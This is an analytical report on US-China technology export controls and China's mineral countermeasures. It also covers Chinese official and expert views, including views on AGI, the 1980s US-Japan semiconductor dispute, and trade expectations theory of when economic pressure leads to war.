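The clearest effect is on prices outside China. Gallium reached $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its price at the start of 2025, while prices inside China held steady. In Europe, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much as in China, and germanium almost three times as much, according to the IEA. Some of the rise probably came from companies stockpiling because they feared things would get worse.

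The controls also caused a shortage of rare earths after April 2025 that forced some carmakers to cut output or temporarily halt production. The trade publication Skillings reported that antimony was so scarce in late 2024 that large European chemical companies declared force majeure, a legal notice that they could not make certain deliveries.

The United States replaced some of the supply it lost. Its imports of unwrought gallium rose sharply in 2025, even though China's share fell below 5 percent. Most of these imports came from countries that recycle gallium from chip-factory waste, so the metal probably came from China originally. Chinese suppliers also smuggled gallium out under false labels.

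Forecasts of the total damage vary enormously because they measure different things. *China germanium and gallium ban could lead to $3.4B hole* reports a US Geological Survey estimate that a complete Chinese ban on the two metals could reduce American output by $3.4 billion, only about 0.01% of the economy. The IEA estimated that the October 2025 rare-earth rules put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure is the full value of the goods whose production might be disrupted, so the actual loss would be far smaller, but it shows why rare earths are a much stronger threat than gallium.

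### Did the pressure change American policy?

The best evidence is the suspension of the expanded American blacklist, which the United States traded directly for relief from China's October 2025 controls. The United States had made a similar trade that July. It had stopped sales of chip design software to China in May, and it allowed them again after China agreed to release more rare earths.

Other changes are harder to attribute to minerals. Triolo reports that the Defense Department withdrew an updated list of Chinese military companies in February 2026 after pressure from the White House, which may have wanted to protect the truce. The government agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 chip five weeks after the truce, but Nvidia had lobbied for such sales and the government stood to profit from them. Tariffs were also raising prices for American consumers, which gave Trump a reason to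 settle apart from rare earths.

China's leverage has clear limits. The United States kept its controls on chipmaking tools, and it issued the remote access rule in November 2026 while China had only suspended its mineral controls. American pressure has not ended China's mineral restrictions either, and Trump and Xi made no headway on them when they met in September 2026, according to Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*. So far, each side has persuaded the other to suspend its newest measures but not its older ones.

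### Why did Beijing hold back in November 2026?

The Commerce Ministry responded to the remote access rule within a day, threatening countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later the ministry extended the suspension of the gallium restrictions. China could have retaliated by letting that suspension expire, without announcing anything new.

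Despite the truce, China retaliated in August 2026 against American restrictions on foreign drones, routers and other equipment, and against an American ban on imports from 43 more Chinese companies over forced labour. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), from a Japanese centre for export-control research, describes five countermeasures, including tighter controls on drone-related exports to the United States and sanctions on seven American companies. China responded mostly in kind and kept its strongest mineral controls in reserve.

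*China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times, covers why Beijing waited this time. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that China's response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies. That damage depends on enforcement, which had barely begun.

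Xi also had political reasons to wait. He wanted stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, and he expected to see Trump again at a December summit in Florida. Trump had meanwhile persuaded Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but might have announced it early as a signal to Trump.

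Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai doubted that China was rewarding Huang's return. He said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and retained a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip rule went further. New tariffs could also lead China to use it. In its tariff notice of 9 November, China suspended a 24 percent duty on American goods for another two months, kept a 10 percent duty, and warned that it might adjust both if Washington replaced tariffs that the courts had struck down.

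Beijing may also have held back less than it seems. Officials can approve fewer licences without ending any suspension, and a slowdown after November would take months to show up in trade figures.

### Will mutual leverage last?

On one reading, the chips and the minerals restrain both countries. Each government knows that a large new restriction would bring a damaging response, so each settles for smaller steps. Triolo expects China's licensing system to constrain American action for at least a decade. The repeated extensions fit the idea of mutual restraint, though two-month extensions also suggest that neither side trusts the arrangement much.

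In the running example, strong controls are worth 4.5 to the leader and waiting is worth 3, so the leader would drop the controls if retaliation caused it a loss of more than 1.5. If stockpiles and new refineries later reduced that loss to 1, the controls would be worth 3.5 and the leader would bring them back. A war would also stop the mineral trade, so the leader's dependence on that trade makes an attack less attractive too.

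The other interpretation is that every use of export controls leads the target to depend less on the restricted goods. The chip controls have pushed Chinese companies towards Huawei, and the mineral controls have pushed other countries to seek alternative suppliers. Governments in advanced economies committed around $65 billion to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023. The United States has launched a $12 billion stockpile, and new projects there and in Malaysia have slightly reduced China's share of rare-earth refining.

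The change is slow, however. Governments have paid out much less than they promised, and total investment in critical minerals fell by 9 percent in 2025. The top refining country's share, averaged across minerals other than rare earths, rose from 70 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025.

Japan's experience supports both readings. After China held back rare earths during a dispute over islands in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and cut its dependence on China from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the next decade. Yet in October 2026 Japan had only months of yttrium left, according to *Japan is Just "Months" Away From Running Out of a Critical Rare Earth Mineral* (Bleeker, 2026). Yttrium is one of the seven rare earths that China has licensed since April 2025, and the United States has no commercial plant to make up the shortage.

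Mutual leverage will therefore probably restrain both countries for several years and then weaken unevenly. China will probably lose its leverage over gallium first, because the market is small and a few new plants could supply much of it. Its leverage over heavy rare earths and magnets will last longer. Stockpiles could help sooner than new production of any of these materials, and the IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost importing countries less than $900 million a year. But stockpiling during a shortage raises prices further, and China's end-use rules make it hard to buy more than a factory currently needs.

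If Chinese leaders expect their leverage to shrink, they have a reason to use it while it still works. American officials have the same incentive with chip controls, which will achieve less once China can make enough memory and advanced processors of its own. Both governments can still gain more by threatening to act than by acting, but a threat becomes less effective as the other side prepares for it.

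## How do Chinese officials and scholars interpret the controls?

How China uses its leverage depends partly on what its leaders think the American controls are for. In public, they describe the controls as a campaign to hold back China's whole development. Many Chinese experts treat the controls as a problem China can manage, outgrow or wait out. Few Chinese statements connect the controls to war, and there is only weak evidence that Beijing expects AGI to settle its rivalry with the United States.

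### What officials have said

Xi Jinping made the broadest charge on 6 March 2023, five months after the first big chip controls. He told delegates at an annual political meeting that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China, according to a state media account reported by RTHK (2023), Hong Kong's public broadcaster. Xi had generally avoided criticising the United States directly in public, according to *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* (Wong, Zhai and Areddy, 2023). AFP's *China's Xi Jinping slams US-led 'suppression'* (2023) reports that he also urged private companies to innovate and become more self-reliant.

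Xi also called on China to "have the courage to fight". The word he used for "fight", *douzheng*, is a standard Communist Party term for political struggle and does not usually mean armed combat. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Xi's foreign minister, Qin Gang, repeated the charge of containment. Qin went further at a press conference the next day, warning that there would be conflict and confrontation if the United States did not change course. His warning concerned American policy as a whole, not chips.

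Chinese ministries have used much the same language for each new rule. In October 2022, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to protect its technological hegemony. In December 2024, the Commerce Ministry called that month's rules economic coercion. After the remote access rule of November 2026, the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun spoke of "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction" (using American law to govern trade between other countries), according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

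Beijing's actions have varied much more than its words, so the words are a poor guide to how angry it is. After the 2022 controls, China filed a case at the World Trade Organization and did little else for several months. In December 2024, it answered new U.S. controls within a day with its near-ban on gallium and related minerals.

In November 2026 the Commerce Ministry also made a complaint specific to that dispute. It said the rule departed from the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state", as Global Times reported, and asked the United States to return to consultation. The Straits Times took this to mean the trade truce. The complaint implies that there is still an agreement worth keeping, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that the United States is determined to contain China whatever China does.

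### Gripped by the neck

Chinese officials describe their dependence on foreign technology as *qia bozi*, literally being gripped by the neck. Translators often render the phrase as "chokepoint", but it describes the position of the dependent buyer, and Chinese writers use it even for goods that nobody has cut off yet. Lifting the controls would not remove the worry about dependence, because Washington could reimpose them.

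CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* argues that this worry came to dominate Chinese chip policy in April 2018, well before the controls of October 2022. ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, had illegally sold Iran products containing American chips. It pleaded guilty and paid a $1.2 billion fine in 2017. The next year, American officials barred it from buying American chips after catching it breaking the settlement and making false statements. ZTE had no workable substitutes, partly because international standards specified many American products. The company had been profitable and growing, but within months it was close to bankruptcy, and President Trump rescued it after Xi asked him to.

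That July, the science ministry's newspaper published a series on 35 technologies that China could not easily replace, seven of them in semiconductors. In November Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told national legislators that China had to avoid "repeating this disaster". By September 2020 Xi was comparing the need for independent technology to China's project to build nuclear weapons.

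The state then put more money into chips. The national chip fund, which started with $21 billion in 2014, received another $35 billion in 2019, and local governments set up 15 funds of their own worth $25 billion. Officials directed this money towards replacing foreign suppliers rather than making the most profitable products. Chinese companies also stockpiled so many chips and machines that foreign executives called their orders "non-market demand".

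CSIS uses this history to support the usual defence of the 2022 controls, which is that Beijing had already chosen self-sufficiency. An American official told CSIS that China's effort before the controls was "already an eleven" on a scale of one to ten.

The history supports only part of that defence. The ban on ZTE was itself an American export control, so the case suggests that such controls do drive a country towards self-reliance and that the damage came earlier.

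Washington punished ZTE in 2018 for breaking the law, whereas the October 2022 rules applied to the whole country, and no Chinese company could escape them by obeying the law. The ZTE affair may have settled China's chip policy, but the 2022 controls better explain why Xi spoke of containment five months later.

In April 2020 Xi also told a party commission that China should make foreign production chains more dependent on it, so that it could deter anyone from cutting off its supplies. China later put that idea into practice with its mineral controls.

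### What the experts disagree about

Some Chinese scholars see a long-running American strategy that does not depend on who is president. In an essay for China-US Focus, Lu Chuanying traces a policy of technological leadership from the Obama administration through both of Trump's terms. His examples include the Stargate program of giant data centres and the AI policy package of July 2025. Saying that the United States seeks leadership is a milder charge than saying it seeks containment, since a country can stay ahead by building faster as well as by holding others back.

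Others think the two countries can manage the contest. Ahead of one of Trump's 2026 visits to China, Tsinghua University published a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues that includes proposals for cooperation on AI safety and disinformation. In it, Qi Haotian describes the relationship in military AI as "coopetition", a mixture of cooperation and competition.

The Chinese press often argues that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 30 November 2026) quoted the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua as saying that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Chen Jing, of a technology research institute, said that Huawei's and Cambricon's processors could already do many of the jobs companies wanted the H200 for, such as running finished models.

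Another expert in the same article, Xiang Ligang, was less optimistic. He said that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive, and that China still lacked the most advanced lithography machines. But he also said that China could match or beat the United States at making AI cheap enough for everyone to use. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper group and has a strong incentive to play down the controls, so Xiang's admissions are better evidence than the newspaper's praise for Chinese chips.

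In November 2026 Zhou Mi, the Commerce Ministry researcher who spoke of patience, gave a different reason for not retaliating, saying Beijing recognises that American agencies have "different practices". If the remote access rule came from officials whom Trump might overrule, China could do better by dealing with him. Dennis Wilder, the former CIA official, thought Trump's support for Jensen Huang had reassured Beijing that the president personally believed in selling technology to China.

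The rule's origins only partly support Zhou, because the National Security Council helped write it and works directly for the president. Blaming the agencies may mainly be convenient, because it lets Beijing condemn the rule without accusing Trump of breaking his word. Zhao Minghao's account, with its "re-escalation switch", assumes less goodwill on Trump's part.

The Chinese government could hold several of these views at once. It could believe that Washington wants to contain China, expect Chinese industry to benefit from the controls in the end, and still try to bargain with a president who likes deals.

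### How much do public statements reveal?

Chinese leaders sometimes tell foreign and domestic audiences different things. In a November 2018 speech, Xi said protectionism was forcing China to "travel the road of self-reliance". CSIS found that state news outlets removed every use of "self-reliance" from their international editions. Officials had become more guarded about industrial policy after Made in China 2025 caused alarm abroad. The party also withheld Xi's April 2020 remarks on foreign dependence for about six months before its journal *Qiushi* published them.

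Experts also address particular audiences. Zhou and Zhao spoke to Bloomberg, an American news agency, and Zhou works for the ministry that decides on retaliation. The Tsinghua essays appeared in English shortly before a presidential visit, when a conciliatory tone was useful. These experts may well be sincere, but a Chinese scholar who thought the controls justified war would have had little chance of publishing that view in the same places.

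Leaks offer a partial check on whether public statements match private views. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) cites a transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made clear that he was devoted to building AGI. Liang had talked openly about that goal in 2024, so in his case the two matched. But he runs a company, and his opinions are weak evidence of what Xi and the generals think. Government spending and retaliation are more reliable evidence of official thinking than spokespeople's statements, though they show Beijing's goals more clearly than its fears.

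### Could the controls lead China to fight?

The belief that the controls are meant to contain China is the most dangerous of these interpretations, because a government that holds it will expect harsher measures to follow. According to trade expectations theory, a state that depends on trade stays at peace while it expects that trade to continue, but may use force once it expects to be cut off.

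In the running example, a rival under strong controls gets 5 minus the harm they do if it waits, and 2 if it fights. Suppose the chip controls do 1 unit of harm and a complete trade embargo would add 3. A rival that expects only the chip controls gets 4 from waiting, so it waits. A rival that is certain an embargo will follow gets only 1 from waiting, so it attacks. With the same controls in place, the rival attacks if it believes the chance of an embargo is above two-thirds. But if war did the rival 4 units of harm instead of 2, it would get nothing from fighting and would wait even if it were sure of the embargo. A nuclear war would do far more harm than that.

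In May 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist at a think tank close to the government, argued that China should recover Taiwan and seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia. She spoke before the first big chip controls and was discussing sanctions much broader than those controls. Seizing TSMC would not have secured a supply of chips, because its factories need foreign parts and repairs. The speech shows that the idea exists in Chinese policy circles, but not that the leadership supports it.

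The ministries did not mention Taiwan or military action in their responses to the November 2026 rule. They promised to defend China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", but officials use that phrase in all sorts of disputes, so it is not a sign of a military threat. Hu Xijin's call to attack American bases was about how China should respond to the bombing of its data centres, not about export controls.

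### Does Beijing expect AGI to be decisive?

Chinese leaders would find chip controls much more alarming if they thought the controls would deny them a decisive technology. The 2026 CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* considers four interpretations of whether China is pursuing AGI and concludes that China's approach is best understood as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

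Many specialists believe that Chinese leaders mainly want to put AI to use throughout the economy. Chan told Congress that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of a race to AGI powerful but misleading. The American Enterprise Institute quotes Xi listing China's strengths in AI as data, a complete industrial system, many uses for the technology and a huge market. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology, much like electricity.

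The Jamestown Foundation (2025) disagrees, arguing that Beijing has treated frontier breakthroughs as a source of national power since 2018, that local governments have promoted AGI since 2020, and that the national "AI+" plan of August 2025 contains AGI-related targets. It sees spreading AI through the economy and pursuing AGI as two parts of one strategy.

Some of this disagreement is about translation, because the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Chan's newsletter, High Capacity, points out that a Beijing city policy on the subject offered the same support for computing, data and models as ordinary AI policies, with no hint of radical social change. The term is harder to read as general-purpose AI in the five-year plan of March 2026, which mentions it separately from general-purpose models, as Zilan Qian notes in ChinaTalk's *How China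 Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. But the plan devotes less than half a sentence to it.

Chinese researchers who expect AGI often imagine a slower route to it than Americans do. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a national move towards AI that learns through robots, vehicles and other physical machines. If AGI has to come that way, a six-month software lead matters less, and China's factories become an advantage. CFR calls the related Chinese argument against relying on large language models "self-serving", since a country short of chips would like to believe that it needs fewer of them. The belief may still be sincere, and it makes an American lead less frightening to those who hold it.

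Chinese companies are closer to the American view. Martin Chorzempa, an economist whom Thompson interviewed, said that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal and that other Chinese developers have told investors they hope to have AI improve itself. He also said these companies see themselves as fast followers, which suggests they do not expect the first country to reach AGI to shut everyone else out.

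The belief that the winner will take everything is easier to find in Washington. According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another of Thompson's interviewees, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it would be "all over" if the United States lost to China in AI. Sheehan doubts this and says that nuclear specialists find it hard to accept. Burdette and Demelash thought beliefs like Bessent's were the most likely to lead to an attack, so American thinking may be the greater worry for now.

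Beijing could change its mind quickly, however. If American models sped up AI research in ways that Chinese companies could not match, Chinese leaders would have reason to doubt both the slow route through robotics and the strategy of following. They might then see chip controls as a threat to China's security as well as its industry.

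## Why did the US-Japan chip conflict stay peaceful?

In the 1980s Japan threatened America's lead in chips. Japanese companies took most of the market for computer memory, and employees of two of them paid undercover FBI agents for secret IBM documents. Charles Sporck, who ran the chipmaker National Semiconductor, said the industry was at war with Japan, though "not with guns and ammunition". The United States responded with price floors, tariffs and opposition to a Japanese takeover, and neither government came close to using force.

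### How Japan took over memory chips

The dispute centred on dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. DRAMs from different makers are almost interchangeable, so a newcomer with good quality and low prices can win customers quickly. According to Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), the American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30 percent to 75 percent. By mid-1985, each country had about 45 percent of the market for all chips.

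That year demand for computers slumped and the memory market shrank by 60 percent. Texas Instruments and Micron were soon the only American companies still making DRAMs for sale to others.

American chipmakers blamed the Japanese government. *The Quiet Renewal of the Japan Chip Pact* (Dryden, 1992) reports that Japan kept foreign chips out with quotas and tariffs until 1975, and that its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) then discouraged companies from buying American ones. *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996) argues that the industry's sympathisers greatly exaggerated MITI's role. Japanese chipmakers had close ties to banks that could carry them through a slump, while American ones suffered from a strong dollar and poor quality control. Irwin also cites a government finding that weak demand caused three-quarters of the American companies' lost revenue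 in 1985, while lost market share caused only a quarter.

### The IBM sting

Japanese computer makers also copied IBM. The House of Representatives' *The Japanese Conspiracy* (1989) explains that a company might wait three or four years for a rival's new computer to come out before it could copy it, so advance information could be worth millions of dollars in sales.

In 1981 the FBI set up a fake consulting firm in California, Glenmar Associates, and IBM gave it real documents to sell. In June 1982, agents arrested three Hitachi employees who had arranged a $495,000 payment for IBM secrets and come to collect them. An engineer from Mitsubishi Electric had bought confidential tapes for about $26,000. The FBI accused 12 Hitachi and five Mitsubishi employees, according to Time's *Now, from the FBI*. Both companies said their staff had thought Glenmar was a legitimate research firm.

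Prosecutors later dropped the charges against the Mitsubishi engineer for lack of evidence, but Hitachi pleaded guilty. Time's *Hitachi pleads guilty* reports that the company had paid $622,000 for the secrets and that the court fined it $10,000. The American government treated the affair as a crime by companies and their employees, much as it later treated Linwei Ding's theft from Google.

### The agreement of 1986

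The trade dispute caused far more trouble between the two governments. In 1985 Micron, followed by larger American chipmakers, accused Japanese companies of dumping, or selling abroad at less than a fair price. The Semiconductor Industry Association also complained that American companies made 83 percent of chip sales in the United States and 55 percent in Europe, but only 11 percent in Japan.

By spring 1986 the Commerce Department had proposed duties of about 20 to 109 percent on newer Japanese DRAMs. The House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 to recommend retaliation if Japan did not open its market. Japan settled at the end of July, just before the duties would have become final.

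The agreement had two main parts. First, the Commerce Department would use each Japanese company's costs to calculate a minimum price for its chips in the United States. Japan would also monitor prices in other countries, where cheap chips would have hurt American exporters. Second, a secret letter recorded the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. Washington treated this as a promise, but Tokyo denied making one.

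MITI had no legal power to make companies cut production, so it issued forecasts of how much they should make and delayed export licences for those that ignored them. Some chips still sold below the price floors. Smugglers reportedly bought them in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them into the United States, where a car boot full of 25,000 chips could save a buyer more than $40,000. In March 1987 the CIA lured sales agents of the Japanese company Oki Electric into selling chips below the minimum price in Hong Kong, and American negotiators then showed the invoices to their Japanese counterparts.

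### Tariffs, a takeover and a research consortium

On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. They were the first American trade retaliation against Japan since the Second World War. Officials attributed $135 million of the total to dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress in opening Japan's market. The goods made up less than half a percent of American imports from Japan that year.

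As Japan complied, Reagan lifted in two steps, by November, the tariffs he had imposed over dumping. The other tariffs stayed until the two countries renewed the agreement in 1991.

Fujitsu's attempt to buy Fairchild Semiconductor caused a separate quarrel. Fairchild had helped found Silicon Valley but was losing money. In October 1986, Fujitsu agreed to buy 80 percent of it in a deal worth about $200 million. Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, called the sale a threat to national security. The Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987) describes months of argument inside the administration. At the Defense Department, Stephen Bryen feared that Japan would go on to buy up the American chip industry, while Richard Armitage thought Fujitsu would bring technology that the American military could use.

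Fairchild already belonged to French-controlled Schlumberger, whose 1979 purchase had met no such resistance. The government had no legal means of stopping Fujitsu (Los Angeles Times, *Deal to Sell Fairchild Semiconductor to Fujitsu Canceled*, 1987). But the opposition delayed the deal so long that the companies abandoned it in March 1987. Sporck's National Semiconductor then bought Fairchild for about half of Fujitsu's price. In 1988 Congress gave presidents the power to block foreign takeovers on security grounds.

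The government also helped American companies compete. In 1987 chipmakers founded Sematech, a research consortium to improve manufacturing. The Defense Department gave it $100 million a year for five years, and the companies had to match that funding.

### What did the measures achieve?

The price floors made memory expensive for American computer makers. DRAM prices normally fall quickly, but the price of a common type rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Part of the rise came from a boom in computer sales, and part from the production cuts that MITI had encouraged.

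Most of the profit went to Japan. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin 1994) notes that Japanese companies made up about 90 percent of the memory producers whose profits the price floor guaranteed. Since the floor did not apply inside Japan, Japanese computer makers could buy chips more cheaply than their foreign rivals. Irwin cites a rough calculation that American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign ones $835 million, while American buyers lost $1.2 billion, a net loss to the United States of about $940 million. The United States gained around 2,300 chipmaking jobs, but another estimate suggests that computer makers cut about as many.

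High prices also encouraged the South Korean companies Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, which the agreement did not cover, to expand. By the mid-1990s, Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the largest DRAM producer. American companies that had left the DRAM market stayed out. Several of them tried to start a joint producer, U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in 1990 because too few computer makers would commit to buying its chips.

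The 20 percent target worked better. The foreign share of Japan's chip market rose from 8.6 percent in late 1986 to 13.4 percent in early 1991 and 20.2 percent at the end of 1992, when the extended deadline expired. Irwin dislikes market-share targets but credits the rise partly to MITI's pressure on Japanese buyers and partly to American companies' greater presence in Japan. In *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, Johnson (1996) reported that the share was over 29 percent by 1996 and credited private companies.

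People still disagree about whether these policies saved the American chip industry. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* credits the trade measures and Sematech with a "dramatic turnaround". Sematech got chipmakers to agree with their suppliers on what new machines should do, and it spread better manufacturing methods among its members. One of its failures was GCA, an American maker of lithography machines, which closed even though Sematech had put $75 million into it.

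Irwin thinks American companies recovered mainly because they moved from memory into microprocessors and custom chips. From 1988 to 1992, sales of microprocessors and similar chips grew by over 20 percent a year, while memory sales grew by about 7 percent. Microprocessors also earned higher profits, because customers could not easily switch to another company's product.

Irwin better explains where the growth came from, since the price floors covered only DRAMs and one other kind of memory. But that other kind may have mattered more than he allows, because Intel still made it and the protected profits could have helped pay for new microprocessors. Sematech could have helped too, because better factories are useful for any chip. Neither side can show how the industry would have done without the policies.

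The 1986 agreement worked poorly as economic prevention. It gave Japanese chipmakers more money to invest in their next products, and Korean competitors later took the memory market from them.

### Why was there no war?

The United States had little reason to start a preventive war, because Japan's success in memory chips hardly changed the military balance. In the running example, a leader that would lose 2 in a war attacks only if it expects its strength to fall by more than 0.2. American companies' share of the DRAM market fell by 50 percentage points, but DRAMs made up only 7 percent of American chip purchases in 1985. Even complete control of memory chips would not have let Japan, which had no nuclear weapons, threaten the United States with force.

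The alliance between the two countries made war even less likely. Japan relied on American protection against the Soviet Union and hosted tens of thousands of American troops. The Pentagon's worry about Japanese chips was that American forces might depend on them in a war with the Soviet bloc. Japan also helped keep technology from that shared enemy. After the sale of milling machines to a Soviet shipyard came to light, a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

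There is direct evidence that the alliance limited American pressure. In January 1985 most of the administration supported setting targets for Japan's imports of manufactured goods. The plan failed after the secretaries of state and defence reminded Reagan of America's "larger interests in Japan", as a White House economist later recalled. A week after imposing the tariffs, Reagan said in his *Radio Address to the Nation on Free Trade* (1987) that relations with "our good friend Japan" were excellent overall. But the alliance did not prevent the tariffs or help Fujitsu.

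The United States and Japan also had no territory to fight over. The United States had returned Okinawa in 1972, and Japan's most serious territorial dispute was with the Soviet Union. A quarrel over chip prices therefore had no obvious way to become a military confrontation, whereas a quarrel between the United States and China could become one over Taiwan.

Japan's willingness to accept limits helped settle the trade conflict. Japan accepted them partly because it needed American customers and American protection, and because export limits that raise prices can be profitable for the exporter. Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased by the 1987 tariffs, which showed Japanese companies that they should follow the ministry's advice. China gets no such benefit from losing access to chips.

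Japan could also meet the American demands. Washington wanted Japanese companies to charge more for their chips and buy more American ones, and Reagan promised to lift the tariffs when they did. Japan had reason to expect trade to continue, unlike in 1941, when the oil embargo led it to expect the opposite.

All these conditions were present at once, so the Japanese case alone cannot show which of them kept the peace. The Soviet Union was not a US ally, and CoCom restricted its access to technology from 1950 until the Soviet collapse in 1991, yet the superpowers did not fight each other. Peace therefore does not require an alliance or a demand for market access, at least between nuclear powers. In Japan's case, the alliance and the small military stakes would probably have prevented war even if the trade talks had failed. The market-access demands and Japan's concessions better explain why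 the two sides reached a deal than why they avoided war.

South Korea's experience supports the same conclusion. In 1992 Micron accused Korean companies of dumping DRAMs, and the Commerce Department proposed duties of up to 87 percent. South Korea, like Japan, was an ally that hosted American troops. The United States rejected its offer of an agreement like Japan's, but the dispute ended with duties of at most about 7 percent and no wider crisis.

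### Japan then and China now

American policy towards China differs from its earlier policy towards Japan in almost every respect that could affect the risk of war:

| | Japan in the 1980s | China since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Main American complaint | Cheap exports and a closed market | Military uses of advanced chips and AI |
| Main tools | Price floors, tariffs and a sales target | Limits on the sale of chips and chipmaking tools |
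| How the target could end the pressure | Raise prices and buy more foreign chips | No stated way |
| American chipmakers | Led the campaign | Mostly want to keep selling |
| Military relationship | Ally that relied on American protection | Nuclear-armed rival |

US chipmakers played a leading part in the conflict with Japan but were reluctant to join the one with China, according to Bown's *How the United States marched the semiconductor industry into its trade war with China*. A company that complains about lost sales will be satisfied once it sells more. But officials who fear what the Chinese armed forces might do with the chips would see more sales to China as making the security problem worse.

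Military relationships probably explain most of the difference between how the United States treated Japan and how it treats China. Japan was much closer than China is today to replacing American companies in an important part of the chip market, but the United States never tried to cut it off from advanced chips or the machines to make them.

When the Cold War ended, the United States and Japan lost their common enemy. The Pentagon paid for a RAND study, Fukuyama and Oh's *The U.S.-Japan Security Relationship After the Cold War*, on how the United States should reconsider the alliance in light of economic competition. The alliance survived, but Japan's economic boom ended at about the same time as the Soviet Union, so we don't know whether the friendship would have lasted if Japan had kept rising fast without a shared enemy.

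The conflict with Japan is good evidence that technology rivalry alone does not produce war. Two countries can spend a decade in dispute over an industry, spy on each other's companies and impose tariffs while remaining allies. But it is little evidence about military adversaries, because the commitment problem hardly arose. Americans did not have to worry that Japan would use its lead in memory chips to dictate terms to them later, since Japan depended on the United States for its defence. China does not depend on the United States in this way, and a promise to buy more American chips would not reassure Washington about how China might use its future strength.

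## When does economic pressure lead to war?

Japan depended heavily on American trade both in the 1980s, when it bargained over chips, and in 1941, when it attacked Pearl Harbor. The political scientist Dale Copeland attributes the difference to Japanese leaders' expectations about future trade. According to his trade expectations theory, which he set out in a 1996 article and developed in books published in 2015 and 2024, dependent states keep the peace while they expect trade to continue. Japanese leaders expected this in the 1980s but had given up hope of it by the end of November 1941.

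### How expectations decide between war and peace

Liberal theorists of international relations argue that trade keeps the peace because countries that fight each other lose the trade between them. Realists, who see states as competing for power and security, argue that trade makes a country vulnerable and gives it a reason to seize what others might withhold. Considerable evidence supports both claims, according to *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay on Copeland's 2015 book. But neither explains why a country that depends on trade stays at peace for decades and then attacks.

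Copeland accepts part of each argument. Trade makes a country richer, so it can afford stronger armed forces. But its industries also come to rely on foreign materials and customers, and losing them can leave it poorer than if it had never traded. He gives an example in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), a debate about the 2015 book. A country produces 100 on its own, 110 with trade, and 85 if its partner later cuts it off. It has 25 at stake, made up of the 10 it gained from trade and the 15 it costs to adjust to the loss.

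Suppose war would leave that country with 95. If it expects a cut-off with probability q, waiting is worth 110 − 25q, so it fights once q passes 60 percent. The same level of trade can accompany peace or war. Copeland argues that Germany traded heavily with its rivals before 1914 but feared that they would shut it out. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little in the early 1970s but expected to trade more, and their relations improved.

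Patrick Shea, a reviewer in the debate, objected that a country can recover from a cut-off by rebuilding the industries it had given up. If it recovered from 85 to 100 halfway through the period, it would average 92.5 after a cut-off, and it would fight only if it thought a cut-off was more than 86 percent likely. Copeland answered that the country's rivals would keep growing in the meantime. A country that took five years to return to 100 might find its rivals at 115 or 130. The danger of an embargo therefore depends on how quickly the target can find substitutes and how fast its rivals are growing.

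Fear of a cut-off can also make one more likely. A dependent state builds a navy to protect its trade routes, or takes control of a region that supplies it. Its trading partner sees a growing threat and restricts trade. The restriction confirms the dependent state's fear, so it arms or expands further. This spiral can begin even if neither side wants a war. Copeland thinks most governments understand the danger and hold back, but a third country's war or a hostile legislature can still start the spiral.

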